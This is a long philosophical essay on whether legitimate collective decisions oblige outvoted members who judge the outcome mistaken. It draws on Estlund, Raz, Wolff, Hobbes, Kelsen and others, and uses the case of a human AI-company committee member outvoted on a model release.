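# Whether legitimate collective decisions oblige members who judge the outcome mistaken

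## What is a legitimate decision, and what would it oblige a member to do?

Political obligation is a moral duty to do what a government, court or similar body has decided, because that body decided it. Philosophers have long disputed whether anyone has such a duty, and most of the literature is about citizens and states. The same question arises wherever a group, such as a jury, club, board or company, decides by a procedure its members accept and one of them thinks the result is wrong. Renzo (2025) observes in *Fighting Unjust Wars* that when a legitimate state gets things right, the duty to obey it typically does not conflict with a person's other important duties. But even authorities that follow their procedures in good faith sometimes get things wrong.

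A release committee at a company that builds AI models votes 4 to 3 to release a new model. One of the three dissenters thinks the evidence for the model's safety is inadequate. She said so before the vote and found the majority's answers weak. The launch now requires her signature on the part she runs. Does the vote oblige her to sign?

### Legitimacy, authority and duty

A decision is legitimate when a body entitled to make it does so through a procedure that meets the relevant moral standards. The committee's decision qualifies if deciding on releases is its job and the members voted under decent rules with the evidence in front of them. The decision need not be right. Sociologists often use the word differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that, for Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when its participants believe in it. In that sense,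 the committee is legitimate if the staff think it is. The moral sense is stricter because the staff's belief is not enough, since everyone in the company could be mistaken.

Authority is the moral power to give other people duties by deciding something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) compares it to promising. Someone who makes a promise gives herself a new duty, and a state with authority over its drivers gives them one when it sets a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Authority is different from the ability to make people comply. Owens remarks in *What Is the Problem with Authority* that a bank robber gives orders but feels no need to present himself as imposing any obligation on the people he robs. The company needs no such authority to cut off the member's access to its systems or dismiss her, but it does need authority to make it wrong of her not to sign.

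Philosophers disagree about whether a legitimate decision always carries authority, partly because they use the words differently. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, calls commands legitimate when the process that produced them makes it morally permissible to issue and enforce them, and he reserves "authority" for the power to require. Monaghan (2022), in *The Limits of Instrumental Proceduralism*, also treats legitimacy as a permission, which on this usage implies no duty to obey. Applbaum (2010), in *Legitimacy without the Duty to Obey*, argued that a ruler can coherently be legitimate even if subjects have no duty to obey. On his account, legitimacy is a moral power, and subjects are liable to that power. This would explain how a responsible citizen can break an unjust law while still recognising its claims. Mikalsen (2024), in *Political Legitimacy*, replied that conceptual analysis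 cannot settle the matter, because what legitimacy implies depends on the moral argument that justifies the right to rule. Applbaum (2024), in *Legitimacy Revisited*, concedes that a free group's decisions ordinarily do support a duty to obey, but he wants the concept to leave room for moral theories that deny it.

Applbaum does not make the duty part of the meaning of "legitimate", and there is a practical reason to follow him in this, whatever one thinks of his larger theory. If the duty were part of the meaning, the outvoted member could deny that she must sign only by disputing the committee's standing, which she may accept.

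The member might have a duty to comply, meaning a moral duty to do her part in the decision, or at least not to obstruct it. Most writers who believe in such a duty take it to be pro tanto, which means it has real weight but stronger reasons can outweigh it. Promises work this way. Renzo points out that two people can make the same promise and only one of them may have to keep it in the end, because the other has a more urgent duty elsewhere. Estlund (2025), in *The Weight of Authority in War*, objects to this way of talking. He thinks that a duty that is outweighed was never a duty in that instance, only something that looked like one, and that saying otherwise commits Renzo to acts that are wrong and permissible at once. The difference matters a little for the committee. If the member is right to refuse to sign, she has still failed to do something she owed her colleagues on Renzo's view,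 but not on Estlund's.

The reason behind a duty to comply is content-independent. Valentini's *The Content-independence of Political Obligation* states the standard idea that the reason to obey a law is that it is the law, whatever the merits of the act it prescribes. The member can test whether she has such a reason by imagining the opposite result. Had the committee voted 4 to 3 to delay, the three who still wanted to release would have had the same kind of reason to hold the model back, whether or not delay was wise. If she thinks they would have been bound, she will find it hard to say that she is not. (Some philosophers hold that a decision with authority also replaces some of her own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them.) A content-independent reason does not prescribe a motive, either. It is enough that she signs, whether out of respect for the vote or for an unrelated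 reason, such as wanting to go home.

### Believing, helping, standing aside and speaking up

The company might now want her to believe that the release is right, do her part in it, refrain from obstructing it, or defend it in public. Managers who ask for "commitment" tend to want all four, but the arguments for each are different.

Belief is the easiest to separate from the rest. A doctor's diagnosis gives the patient a reason to believe something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this theoretical authority, in contrast to practical authority, which gives people reasons to act. A vote to release is a directive, so whatever authority it has is practical. Estlund gives the example of a man whose country taxes him more than is just. The law came from a well-run democratic process in which his objections were heard and answered, and he rightly thinks the answer inadequate. Estlund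 holds that the law still binds him, within limits, but gives him no strong reason to change his mind about justice. The committee member is in much the same position. The disagreement of four informed colleagues is a reason to reconsider her view, but she may do that honestly and reach the same conclusion.

Doing her part means signing, and whether she can do that honestly depends on what the signature certifies. If it certifies that her team has run the tests assigned to it, she can sign truthfully and still think the tests were too weak. But if it certifies that she judges the model safe enough to release, she would be asserting something she believes is false, and a duty to act on a decision does not include a duty to lie about what one thinks of it. A company that expects dissenters to comply would do well to ask them for signatures they can honestly give.

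A duty not to obstruct is weaker than a duty to comply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some theorists think legitimate authority only ever creates a duty not to interfere with enforcement, and never a duty to do as directed. Foreign governments are a clear example, since they ought not to meddle in a legitimate state's affairs but nobody thinks they have to obey its laws. For the committee member, the weaker duty would rule out hiding test files or tampering with the deployment system, but she could still say, "Someone else will have to sign this." If the company's rules make her signature indispensable, however, she can avoid stopping the launch only by signing. Whether withholding her signature counts as obstruction depends on why the rules require it. It doesn't if the company wanted each signatory to have a veto, but it does if the signature is a formality to record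 that work is complete, because she would then be undoing a vote that she lost.

A duty to defend the decision in public is the hardest of the four to derive from an argument about authority. Estlund's taxpayer owes the money, but the argument does not require him to tell his neighbours that the tax is fair. If the committee member defended the decision publicly, she would be giving outsiders a reason to trust a judgment that she does not share, and they might rely on it. She could truthfully say that the committee heard the objections and decided by majority, which describes the procedure without endorsing the result. A particular role can add further duties. A company spokesperson takes the job knowing that it consists largely of presenting other people's decisions, though even that does not obviously extend to saying false things about safety. If the member has a duty to defend the decision,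 it comes from a role of this kind and not from the vote alone.

Conversely, she might come to believe that the majority was right and still have a duty not to sign, for example because her signature would certify that her team had finished its tests when it had not.

### Mistaken decisions and illegitimate ones

"The safety evidence is inadequate" can be a complaint about several different faults, and they do not have the same consequences.

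On most accounts, a committee's decision can be legitimate even if it is unwise or unjust. It is unwise if the majority wrongly judged the evidence good enough, so that the model will have to be withdrawn within a month at great expense. A decision that puts a serious risk on people who will get nothing from the product, for instance, is unjust. John Rawls held that institutions may be legitimate but unjust, since legitimacy is a weaker requirement than justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philip Pettit separates the question of whether a state imposes the right social order (justice) from the question of whether it imposes that order in an appropriate way (legitimacy).

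The usual argument that mistaken decisions can be binding uses the example of a jury. Estlund thinks that if a jury convicts an innocent defendant after a proper trial, the jailer has a moral duty not to release him, and that if a jury acquits someone who is guilty, other people have a duty not to punish him privately. If verdicts were binding only when correct, jailers would have to decide every case again for themselves. The argument is strong, but it depends on features of trials that a company committee may lack, such as cross-examination and two sides with equal standing. Estlund himself says that verdicts would not bind jailers if trials had no tendency to get the answer right.

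A decision outside the body's remit creates no duty for its members, even if it is a good decision. If the company's rules reserve the release of its most capable models to the board, for example, a committee vote to release one obliges nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a narrower example from the workplace. A manager may have authority to specify what employees do at work, in which case an employee should not refuse an instruction because another task would be more efficient. But the manager's authority may not extend to ruling out refusal because the task is dangerous or immoral. Grave enough injustice might therefore put a decision outside the remit, which blurs the line between unjust decisions and those beyond the remit. Renzo draws the line by good faith. He argues that an authority can create a duty to take part in a serious injustice if it errs honestly, but not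 if it intends the injustice, because no normative power extends that far.

Lastly, the procedure itself can be broken. In Monaghan's example, a bribed judge's decision is not legitimate even if the defendant is guilty. Monaghan extends this to what he calls predictable failures, where the procedure is badly suited to the case or works from bad inputs, and argues that these undermine legitimacy in a way that honest mistakes do not. If the head of the launch team kept the worst test results from the committee, or if a group set up to judge product quality had to rule on biological risk with no one present who understood it, a wrong answer was predictable. How far Monaghan's standard should reach is debatable, because almost any error looks predictable afterwards.

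The outvoted member has to work out whether she is calling the decision mistaken or challenging its legitimacy. If her colleagues saw the evidence and weighed it differently, she thinks a legitimate body made a mistake. If a company rule forbade any vote before the tests were complete, or if someone withheld the results, she is challenging the decision's legitimacy, and she could do that even if she thought the model harmless. If her challenge succeeded, the vote would no longer give her a reason to cooperate, but she could still have ordinary reasons to do so for the time being, such as avoiding a chaotic half-launch.

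### The voter, the employee and the outsider

Only seven people voted. The outvoted member had an equal say and a chance to persuade the rest, so if fair participation obliges anyone to comply, it obliges her. An engineer who loads the model onto the servers had no vote. If the engineer has a duty to comply, it must come from something else, perhaps from having taken the job or from the value of having someone settle such questions.

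People outside the company are in a third position, and Renzo explains why this matters. When a court convicts an innocent person in good faith, the same consideration might oblige the guard to hold him and oblige him to accept being held, because both are subject to the court. Suppose instead that a state orders its citizens to dispose of toxic substances in a way that unjustly harms people across the border. Its authority may give its citizens some duty to comply, but it gives the people across the border no duty to put up with the harm. Outsiders whom the released model might injure are likewise not subject to the company's authority, so a vote of 4 to 3, or even 7 to 0, does not oblige them to bear the risk.

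A member who judges a legitimate decision mistaken is not necessarily free to refuse to carry it out. In the debate about soldiers whose legitimate state orders them into an unjust war, one camp says that the justice of the war is not for the soldier to judge, and the other says that no order can license killing the innocent. Renzo takes a middle position. He thinks the soldier must obey unless he is justified in believing that the state has made a mistake and is sufficiently confident of it, and that he should look harder the more likely and more serious the mistake is. Estlund replies that there must be other exceptions, because a soldier should refuse to contribute to the imminent collapse of civilisation even if he is not quite certain that the order is mistaken. Estlund still thinks that a command can sometimes make it permissible to take part in a wrongful war. He defends this for cases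 where the authority has done all that anyone could expect to avoid the mistake and has already weighed any relevant evidence the soldier has.

Estlund's condition about evidence applies well to a release decision, although war is an imperfect comparison because soldiers kill on purpose, while a release exposes people to harm that may never happen. A member has a weaker case for refusing if her colleagues examined her evidence and rejected it than if she knows of a failed test that the committee never saw.

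Theories of political obligation are mostly attempts to justify rule over people who never agreed to it and cannot easily leave. An employee has signed a contract and can usually resign, so consent may be a stronger basis for obligation in a company than in a state. Democratic equality may be a weaker one, because she has no vote on who manages her.

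## Can someone consistently oppose a decision and think it should be carried out?

The outvoted committee member believes that the company should hold the model back. She also accepts that the committee was entitled to decide, which seems to commit her to believing that the company should release it. The philosopher Richard Wollheim described this problem in his 1962 essay "A Paradox in the Theory of Democracy". He imagined democracy as a machine that takes in citizens' choices and produces a choice of its own. Futility Closet's *By the People* (2025) reprints his question of why someone who fed in one choice and got back another should "feel any obligation to accept it".

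Before that question comes one about consistency. González-Ricoy, in *Democratic Legitimacy and the Paradox of Persisting Opposition*, sets out the paradox in four steps. With delay and release as the two policies, they are:

1. The company ought to delay the release.
2. The company ought to do what the committee's majority chooses.
3. The majority chose to release.
4. So the company ought to release.

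The company cannot do both. Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3, and she knows that step 3 is true. So it seems she must give up either her opinion of the model or her commitment to the committee.

### Giving up one of the two beliefs

She could revise step 1. Perhaps she only wanted a delay if most of the committee agreed. González-Ricoy calls this the pure proceduralist solution, and his best objection is that it cannot work if everyone adopts it. He imagines a diner, Mary, who distrusts her own taste and votes for whatever she expects her friends to order. This is sensible as long as some of her friends know what they want. If they were all like Mary, each vote would depend on the others and the majority's choice would be indeterminate. The objection is especially strong for a committee that exists to assess evidence. The company asks seven people because it hopes that seven judgments will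 be better than one, and a member who votes as she expects the others to vote has withheld hers. The solution also doesn't fit the member who has the problem, because she still thinks after the vote that the majority got it wrong.

Alternatively, she could weaken step 2 and support majority rule only when it produces the right result. González-Ricoy attributes this position to the philosopher Richard Arneson, who thinks that anyone able to put the correct policy into effect should do so even if others disagree. Such a person might still go along with a bad decision for fear of dismissal or because open defiance would do harm. But if the committee member could disable the launch without anyone finding out, and she thinks the vote itself is a reason not to, she values the procedure for more than its results. González-Ricoy objects that Arneson's position evades the paradox, which is about someone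 who sincerely holds both beliefs. That is true, but Arneson could reply that nobody should hold both.

### Two questions, two answers

Most solutions let the voter believe both that A is right and that B, the option that won, should go ahead. *Wollheim's paradox of democracy*, a 1967 reply in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, argues that she is answering two questions that involve different factors, and that her two "oughts" look inconsistent only because they are worded similarly. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron later spelled out what the questions might be, in a passage that González-Ricoy quotes. On his account, the voter's belief that A is right is her contribution to a disagreement, while her belief that B should go ahead answers the question of what to do given that people disagree. If someone asks the committee member which option the evidence supports, she will say "delay".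 If the launch team asks her what the committee has decided and whether they should proceed on that basis, she can say "yes, release" without contradicting herself.

Wollheim had suggested something similar. He distinguished direct principles, which judge a policy by what it is (a lie, say, or a murder), from oblique principles, which judge it by something an institution has done to it, such as choosing it. He thought that a judgment based on a direct principle could stand together with one based on an oblique principle, as long as the principles themselves were compatible. González-Ricoy thinks this is correct but underdeveloped, and his own solution separates substantive legitimacy from procedural legitimacy. She thinks that delay is the right policy on the substantive level, and that the company should follow its committee on the procedural level. Her judgments don't conflict in the way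 that duties do when someone can save a life only by lying. The duties to save life and to tell the truth both concern what to do, so one of them has to give way. González-Ricoy illustrates the two levels with Egypt in 2013, when the army deposed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi. Some Egyptians who disliked Morsi's policies may have demonstrated against the coup because he had won an election, and it would have been consistent for them to do so.

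Hansson (1993), in *A Resolution of Wollheim's Paradox*, treats the problem as one about preferences. A democrat who favours delay can rank the four combinations of what the committee decides and what the company then does, instead of ranking only delay and release. She might put "the committee chooses delay and the company delays" first, "the committee chooses release and the company releases" second, and the two combinations in which the company ignores its committee last. This ranking is consistent, and it explains how she could vote for delay on Monday and help with the launch on Tuesday, since her favourite combination is no longer available once the committee has chosen release. But a colleague who worries more about the risk could just as consistently put "the committee chooses release and the company delays anyway" second.

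All of these solutions remove the contradiction, but none shows that she should go along with the vote. González-Ricoy points out that the same puzzle would arise for someone who believed that the policy chosen by the Pope, experts or a lottery ought to prevail. Someone who believes in lotteries can consistently oppose a policy and want it carried out because it won the draw, but that doesn't give anyone else a reason to obey lotteries. A democrat who breaks a democratic law isn't necessarily a hypocrite either, since she may believe that the majority's choice gives her a real reason to obey but that she has a stronger reason not to.

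González-Ricoy therefore adds reasons for respecting the majority. Colleagues may hold different but reasonable views and still need a common course of action. A group also has some claim to make its own choices, including bad ones. In his example, a citizen is certain what a just tax system would be and has the power to impose it, but she defers to the vote because she does not want to make herself a benevolent dictator. He says these reasons can be outweighed and may lapse when the voters were misinformed.

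He also restricts the argument to decisions that affect only the group's members, which excludes declarations of war, fisheries policy and limits on greenhouse emissions because they impose burdens on other people. Releasing an AI model resembles these decisions more than it resembles tax reform. The majority may have some right to risk the company's money on a mistake, but it is hard to see how that right could extend to strangers' safety. The need for a common course of action is a stronger reason here, since the company has to do something about the model whoever is affected. But this reason is weaker when one of the options can be postponed. A legislature needs a budget by the end of the year even if its members disagree, while a company can often run more tests before it decides on a release.

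### What she believes she ought to do

Even if a member can consistently believe both that delay was the better policy and that the company should follow the vote, she has to decide either to sign the form or not to.

Many philosophers think rational coherence requires her either to intend to do what she believes she ought to do or to give up that belief. They often call this the enkratic principle, after a Greek word for self-control. The "ought" here is her final judgment about her own action, after she has considered everything, including the vote. "The committee should have chosen delay" is a judgment about the committee, and does not by itself commit her to any intention about the form.

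Compliance is therefore coherent if she thinks the majority was mistaken but concludes that, now it has voted, she ought to sign. It breaches the requirement if she concludes that the risk is too serious for her to take part but signs anyway because she dreads arguing with her manager. Refusing also breaches it if she believes she ought to sign but can't bring herself to do it because she resents losing, even though refusing may feel like integrity. If she has not decided what she ought to do, she has no judgment for her intention to match.

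She can satisfy the requirement by changing either one. A person who signs against her conviction and then talks herself into believing that signing was right has become coherent, but not in a way that anyone would admire. Coherence is also a poor guide to morality, because if she believed that every majority vote settles what she ought to do, she could coherently sign off on a catastrophe.

Some philosophers doubt that coherence is a requirement. In *Giving Up the Enkratic Principle*, Field argues against the requirement for beliefs. Suppose it is rational to stand firm when an equally well-informed person disagrees with you. After careful work on a doctoral thesis about this question, a student wrongly concludes that people ought to move towards the other person's view. Then her partner disagrees with her about politics. If she stands firm, she does what rationality requires but goes against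 her own view of what it requires. Becoming less confident would be coherent, but it is not what rationality requires. She could give up her view about disagreement, but then she would be ignoring her evidence for it. Field therefore drops the requirement and treats coherence as a fallible sign that a person does not deserve blame.

Field notes that most philosophers think the requirement applies to action too, but she confines her own argument to belief. If a similar argument holds for action, acting against one's own verdict might not always be irrational. Suppose a clever colleague convinces the committee member that a vote binds its losers whatever the danger. If she still could not bring herself to sign, she would be incoherent, but not signing might be a better response to the danger than following her theory. The dispute makes little difference to ordinary compliance, because someone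 who believes that she ought to sign and does so is coherent anyway.

### Obeying against the balance of reasons

The legal scholar Heidi Hurd thinks there is something irrational about obedience itself. In *Challenging Authority*, she describes a driver who stops at a red light at two in the morning, on an empty road with perfect visibility. The light would be useless as advice, but the driver waits because she takes it as a command.

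Hurd contrasts commands with advice, which only gives people evidence about reasons they already have, and with requests, which add a new reason for the listener to weigh against the others. A command is meant to stop the listener from acting on some of those other reasons. A mother who tells her son to take his umbrella "because I told you to", for example, does not want him to weigh her instruction against his dislike of umbrellas. Hurd argues that rationality requires people to act on the balance of the reasons available to them. If an authority can require them to act against that balance as they see it, then obeying it is irrational. She concludes that the traditional idea of legal authority is incoherent, and that the law can at most be a source of good advice about what people ought to do anyway.

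This does not show that the committee member would be irrational to sign. If she gives weight to the vote, perhaps because her colleagues had the same say as she did, she may now have more reason to sign than to refuse, even though she had more reason to delay than to release when the meeting began. She would then be treating the vote like a request, which Hurd does not consider incoherent. Hurd's argument counts against signing only if refusal still seems better to the member after she has given the vote its due weight. But the kind of reason a request provides is weaker than a duty as people usually understand it, since someone who turns down a request has not necessarily wronged anyone.

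Joseph Raz, whose work Hurd draws on for her account of commands, defended the stronger idea that a decision can be a reason that replaces some of a person's other reasons. He called such reasons pre-emptive and illustrated them in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) with the case of an arbitrator. Two people who cannot settle a dispute agree to let a third decide it. The arbitrator should base her decision on the reasons that already apply to them, such as what their contract says and who failed to deliver. Once she has decided, the parties ought to do as she says because she says so. A party who weighed the award against his own reading of the contract would be counting the contract twice, because the arbitrator has already considered it. If each party would follow the award only when he agreed with it, there would be no point in asking her to decide.

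In Raz's example of arbitration, the loser may still think the award is wrong. The award replaces only the reasons the arbitrator was supposed to consider. Raz allows the parties to disregard it if she was drunk or had taken a bribe, or if important new evidence turns up.

Hurd sets out Raz's account and concludes that this sort of authority makes no sense. But people sometimes have good reasons not to act on their own assessment of a case. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Raz describes Ann, whose friend brings her an investment offer late one evening that expires at midnight. Ann is too tired and upset to trust her judgment, so she turns the offer down without deciding whether it is a good one. Hurd could answer that Ann's tiredness is one of the reasons in the balance, so Ann is still acting on the balance. But if the balance can include reasons to distrust or set aside one's own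 assessment, Hurd's rule of rationality allows deference, and the disagreement is mostly about how to describe it. If the balance can't include such reasons, it is hard to see why anyone should accept the rule.

If the committee's vote is like an arbitrator's award, the member may no longer refuse to carry it out on the ground that the safety tests covered too little, because her colleagues had to settle that question. She may still refuse if a new test fails the next morning.

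The comparison is imperfect, however, because the people in Raz's case chose a neutral third party and will bear the result themselves, whereas the committee consists of colleagues who may have a stake in the launch, and much of the risk falls on outsiders who never agreed to let it decide. Raz thinks a decision has pre-emptive force only when following it helps people act on reasons that already apply to them, and a vote could fail that test even if everyone followed the rules.

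### Autonomy

Wolff (1970), in *In Defense of Anarchism*, objects to obedience on moral grounds. He argues that people who can choose and reason have an obligation to take responsibility for what they do. They must therefore work out for themselves what they ought to do, and although they may listen to advice, they have to judge whether it is good. An authority claims a right to obedience, and to obey is to do something because a person told you to. An autonomous person never acts for that reason, so she can never accept that anyone has authority over her. Wolff concludes that a person must either treat every government as illegitimate and judge each command on its merits, or give up autonomy in politics.

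Wolff does not think anarchists should break every law. On a sinking ship, he would follow the captain's orders about the lifeboats because confusion would be dangerous. He denies that this is obedience, because he would do the same if the others were following an ordinary passenger's orders. Likewise, the committee member could sign because a half-finished launch would be worse than either alternative. But on Wolff's view, she would then have as much reason to go along with an executive who had bypassed the committee, if the consequences were the same. Many people would think she owes the committee something she does not owe the executive, and Wolff has to regard this as a mistake.

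Part of the conflict comes from Wolff's definition of obedience. A duty to comply applies only to what a member does, whatever her motives. She can decide for herself that she ought to sign, and sign for that reason, without surrendering her judgment. Wolff would still deny that the vote gave her a duty, but his remarks about motive do not prove him right.

Raz's account suggests a further reply to Wolff, which is that a person can take responsibility for deciding whom to follow. The committee member might check that the question was within the committee's remit, that her colleagues had seen the test results and that nobody had a hidden interest, and then conclude that she ought to accept their verdict on the evidence. Wolff describes taking responsibility as making the final decision about what one should do, and she seems to have made it. He would object that she has stopped judging the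 particular act. But he admits that a patient who commits himself to whatever treatment the doctor prescribes gives up some autonomy and may be reasonable to do so. He even wonders whether, in a world of technical expertise, it is ever reasonable not to. This is hard to reconcile with his later claim that giving up the commitment to autonomy is out of the question. A more plausible view is that autonomy is valuable and people sometimes have good reason to give up a little of it.

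Wolff also concedes, more importantly for a committee, that autonomy and authority are compatible when everyone affected has agreed to the rules. If a community unanimously adopts principles for settling economic disputes, a member who later loses a case must accept the arbitration board's ruling "whatever it decides", because the principles came from his own will. Wolff does not extend this to ordinary majority rule. Someone who has merely promised to obey the majority is bound by the promise, he says, but forfeits her autonomy by making it.

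The line between these cases may not be as sharp as Wolff needs, since the loser in arbitration also has to act on a ruling he thinks is wrong. If there is a difference, it presumably lies in the principles that guide the board. A release committee could be either kind of case. If all seven members had agreed in advance on what the tests had to show, and the four voted for release because they thought the model met that standard, the dissenter would be bound by a ruling made under principles she had accepted. If the committee had no agreed standard and just counted hands, then on Wolff's view she would be bound only by whatever promise she had made to accept the count.

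## Is correct procedure enough to create an obligation?

The positivist extreme is the view that correct enactment is enough to create a duty, whatever the content of the decision. Hardly any philosopher defends this view without qualification, but people rely on it whenever they answer a complaint about a decision with "it was properly authorised". For example, an outvoted member who asks why she should sign may be told only that the committee was entitled to decide and followed its rules.

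The view that correct procedure is enough to create an obligation is appealing because members disagree about outcomes. Suppose a committee has a rule that everyone must follow the vote unless the result is clearly unsafe, and a proposal passes four to three. If the three who lost think the result is clearly unsafe and the four who won do not, the rule returns them to the argument they were having before the vote. They can still agree on the vote count, so if they want to end the argument, they need a rule that makes the vote binding regardless of what was decided.

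### Hobbes on the dissenting minority

Thomas Hobbes made this case in *Leviathan* (1651). In Part I, *Of Man*, he compares disputes about what is reasonable to disputes about a set of accounts. Skilled people get sums wrong, and many people's approval does not make a sum correct. So unless the parties choose an arbitrator and accept his answer, they will come to blows or never settle the matter. Hobbes does not claim that the arbitrator will be right, or that a majority would be.

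In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes considers people who voted against the ruler the majority chose. "He that dissented must now consent with the rest", he writes, or the others may justly destroy him. If the dissenter joined the assembly voluntarily, he tacitly agreed to accept whatever the majority decided, and even protesting breaks that agreement. If he never joined, he must still submit or remain in the state of war that preceded government, where anyone may kill him without injustice. He also cannot excuse himself by claiming that the ruler broke the terms on which people accepted his rule. Others would deny it, nobody would have authority to settle the dispute, and they would be fighting again.

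Applied to the committee, this would forbid the outvoted member to keep saying that the evidence is inadequate, even if she signed. But Hobbes's two reasons for obedience are a promise, which binds only those who made it, and the danger of war, whose force as a reason depends on how bad the alternative to obedience is. Neither is the bare fact that people followed a procedure, so they do not quite support the positivist extreme. Hobbes thought that the worst a government does to its people is scarcely noticeable beside the miseries of civil war, whereas the committee member's refusal to sign would probably just delay the launch.

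### Valid law without a duty to obey

Two claims by the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen (1881–1973) together seem to imply that anything is binding if the right people enacted it in the right way. In *General Theory of Law and State*, he writes that to call a norm valid is to assume that it has "binding force" for the people whose behaviour it regulates. In *The Dynamic Aspect of Law*, he adds that a legal norm is valid because of how people created it, so "any kind of content might be law". Some readers think that by "valid" Kelsen meant only that a norm belongs to a legal system, but the Argentine legal philosopher Carlos Nino argues in *Some Confusions Surrounding Kelsen's Concept of Legal Validity* that Kelsen did equate validity with binding force.

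According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law*, however, Kelsen held that law is binding only from the point of view of someone who presupposes that people ought to follow the constitution, and that nobody is rationally required to presuppose this. He remarked that even an anarchist who taught law could describe it as a system of valid norms without approving of it. Raz called such descriptions detached statements, and gave the example of a Catholic priest who is an expert in Jewish law and can argue about what it requires without accepting it. The company's lawyer could likewise tell the committee member, "Under the charter, you have to sign", while hoping that she refuses.

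Legal positivism, despite its name, does not imply the positivist extreme either. It holds that whether a rule is law depends on social facts, such as enactment, and not necessarily on the rule's merits. H. L. A. Hart, who defended the theory in *The Concept of Law* (1961), thought that people should be able to recognise a rule as law and still judge it too wicked to obey. Raz, another legal positivist, argued in *The Authority of Law* (1979) that there is no general obligation to obey the law even in a society whose legal system is just.

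In *Dworkin and Legal Positivism*, Nino separates several claims that are called positivism. One is that legal standards can be distinguished from moral ones. Another is that a community and its officials have a moral duty to obey and apply any legal system in force, whatever its rules say. A person can accept the first claim without accepting the second. Legal theorists call the second claim ideological positivism, because it is a moral and political position rather than an account of what law is.

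### What makes the procedure binding?

Nino (1991) argues in *The Epistemological Moral Relevance of Democracy* that enacting a rule gives people reasons to act only through an underlying moral principle. On his account, an enacted rule is a collection of facts about what people do, expect and approve of, and no fact by itself justifies an action. "She ought to sign" does not follow from "four people voted for release" without a further premise, such as that people should keep their agreements.

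The further premise may make the vote unnecessary. If the relevant principle is that nobody should expose strangers to serious risk, the member can apply it to the release directly. Nino mentions the leader of a conservative group who recommended a plebiscite on divorce on Argentine television, because he expected most people to oppose it. The man saw no reason to abide by a contrary result, since he thought divorce was against the moral law. Nino thinks enactment clearly matters when it changes the facts of a situation, or when people need a common rule whose content is morally indifferent, such as which side of the road to drive on. He also thinks democratic discussion can help people find out what is right, but that supports only procedures that are reliable.

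A defender of the positivist extreme could answer that the principle behind the vote is "do what the authorised body decides". But something has to make that principle binding. Kelsen himself says that issuing a command is not enough to bind anyone, because a norm is valid only if a higher norm authorised someone to create it. The launch manager can ask for a signature because the committee voted, and the committee can vote on releases because the board gave it that power. The board gets its powers from company law, which was made by a legislature that gets its powers from a constitution. The chain ends at a first constitution that nobody had legal authority to make. Kelsen concludes that people who treat anything below that constitution as valid law must presuppose that the constitution is valid. This is a reasonable account of legal reasoning, but it doesn't explain why the committee member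 should presuppose the constitution's validity.

Voting on the procedure would not help. González-Ricoy points out that people who disagree about policies are also likely to disagree about how to choose between them, and about how to choose that method. Suppose two of the seven members think that releasing a dangerous model should take five votes. The committee could decide this by simple majority, but the two could reply that changing the voting rule should also take five votes.

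Every justification has to stop somewhere, so the regress alone is not a decisive objection, but the stopping point matters. If the justification stops at the value of peace, for example, the duty comes from that value and may not exist where peace is not at stake. If it stops at the procedure itself, the member still has no reason to accept the procedure.

Kelsen's remarks on revolutions raise a further problem for the positivist extreme. He says that when a revolution succeeds and people by and large obey the new constitution, they presuppose it instead of the old one. If the revolution fails, the revolutionaries' acts count as treason. Courts may well have to reason this way. But if moral duty worked like this, the staff would owe an executive who seized the committee's powers the same obedience they had owed the committee, as soon as enough of them complied.

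### What a majority can settle

The German philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin rejects the idea that the member's duty comes from the majority's decision rather than merely from the committee's authorisation. In *Über die ethischen Grundlagen der Demokratie* ("On the Ethical Foundations of Democracy"), a 2013 lecture, he argues that if a majority were enough for legitimacy, many dictatorships would be legitimate. His main example is the Nazi regime, which he claims came to power through majority decisions of the people. That is doubtful, since the Nazi party never won a majority of votes in a free national election, but his argument does not depend on it. Nino (1996), in *The Constitution of Deliberative Democracy*, describes the constitution that Augusto Pinochet's military government put to a plebiscite in Chile in 1980. It passed, although Nino considers many of its provisions grotesquely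 undemocratic. Even if every vote for it had been free and honest, it is hard to believe that the count alone would have obliged the minority to help carry out those provisions. Nida-Rümelin thinks democracy consists chiefly in equal individual rights and equal citizenship, with majority voting as an important device within it.

Following the eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet, he also points out that majority preferences among three options can form a cycle. Suppose the committee could also release the model to a small group of testers.

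| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Full release | Delay | Limited release |
| Two | Limited release | Full release | Delay |
| Three dissenters | Delay | Limited release | Full release |

Full release beats delay by 4 to 3, but delay beats limited release by 5 to 2, and limited release beats full release by 5 to 2. If the chair takes the options in pairs and drops the loser each time, the option left out of the first vote always wins. For example, full release wins if the committee first compares delay with limited release, but limited release wins if it first compares full release with delay. "The majority decided" is then a poor explanation of why the dissenters should comply, because a majority preferred another option to whichever one won, and the order of voting determined the winner.

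Changing the voting rule would not solve the problem in general. Nida-Rümelin cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no rule for ranking three or more options can satisfy all four of a set of modest conditions. Roughly, the rule must accept any set of preferences, respect unanimous ones, give nobody the power to dictate the result, and rank any two options without regard to a third.

A bolder defender might adopt the pure proceduralism that González-Ricoy rejects, and say that the majority's choice settles what the right policy is. If everyone votes on that view, the result is indeterminate. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each want to release the model if, and only if, a majority wants to release it. If Ana expects the other two to vote the same way, she will vote with them. If she expects them to split, whichever option she picks will win, so she has no basis for choosing. Ben and Chloe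 have the same problem. A vote of 2 to 1 would be unstable, since the person who lost would want to switch. Unanimous release and unanimous delay are both stable, and the voters have no reason to prefer one over the other, because each wants only to match the majority, whatever the safety tests show.

One independent voter may not be enough to fix this. If Ana has read the test results and will vote for delay however the others vote, Ben and Chloe might join her. But they might also both vote for release, each correctly expecting the other to do so. The voters' preferences guarantee a particular result only if at least two of them independently favour the same option.

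Voters therefore need some standard other than the vote to decide how to vote. Nino objects similarly to the theory that morality is whatever a society's majority accepts. If it were true, every minority would be wrong by definition, and a society could not improve by adopting what had been a minority view. These objections don't refute the narrower view that members should vote on the evidence and then do what the majority chose. But anyone who holds it accepts that the majority can be mistaken, and has to explain why even a grave mistake never affects the duty to comply.

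### The value of settling a question

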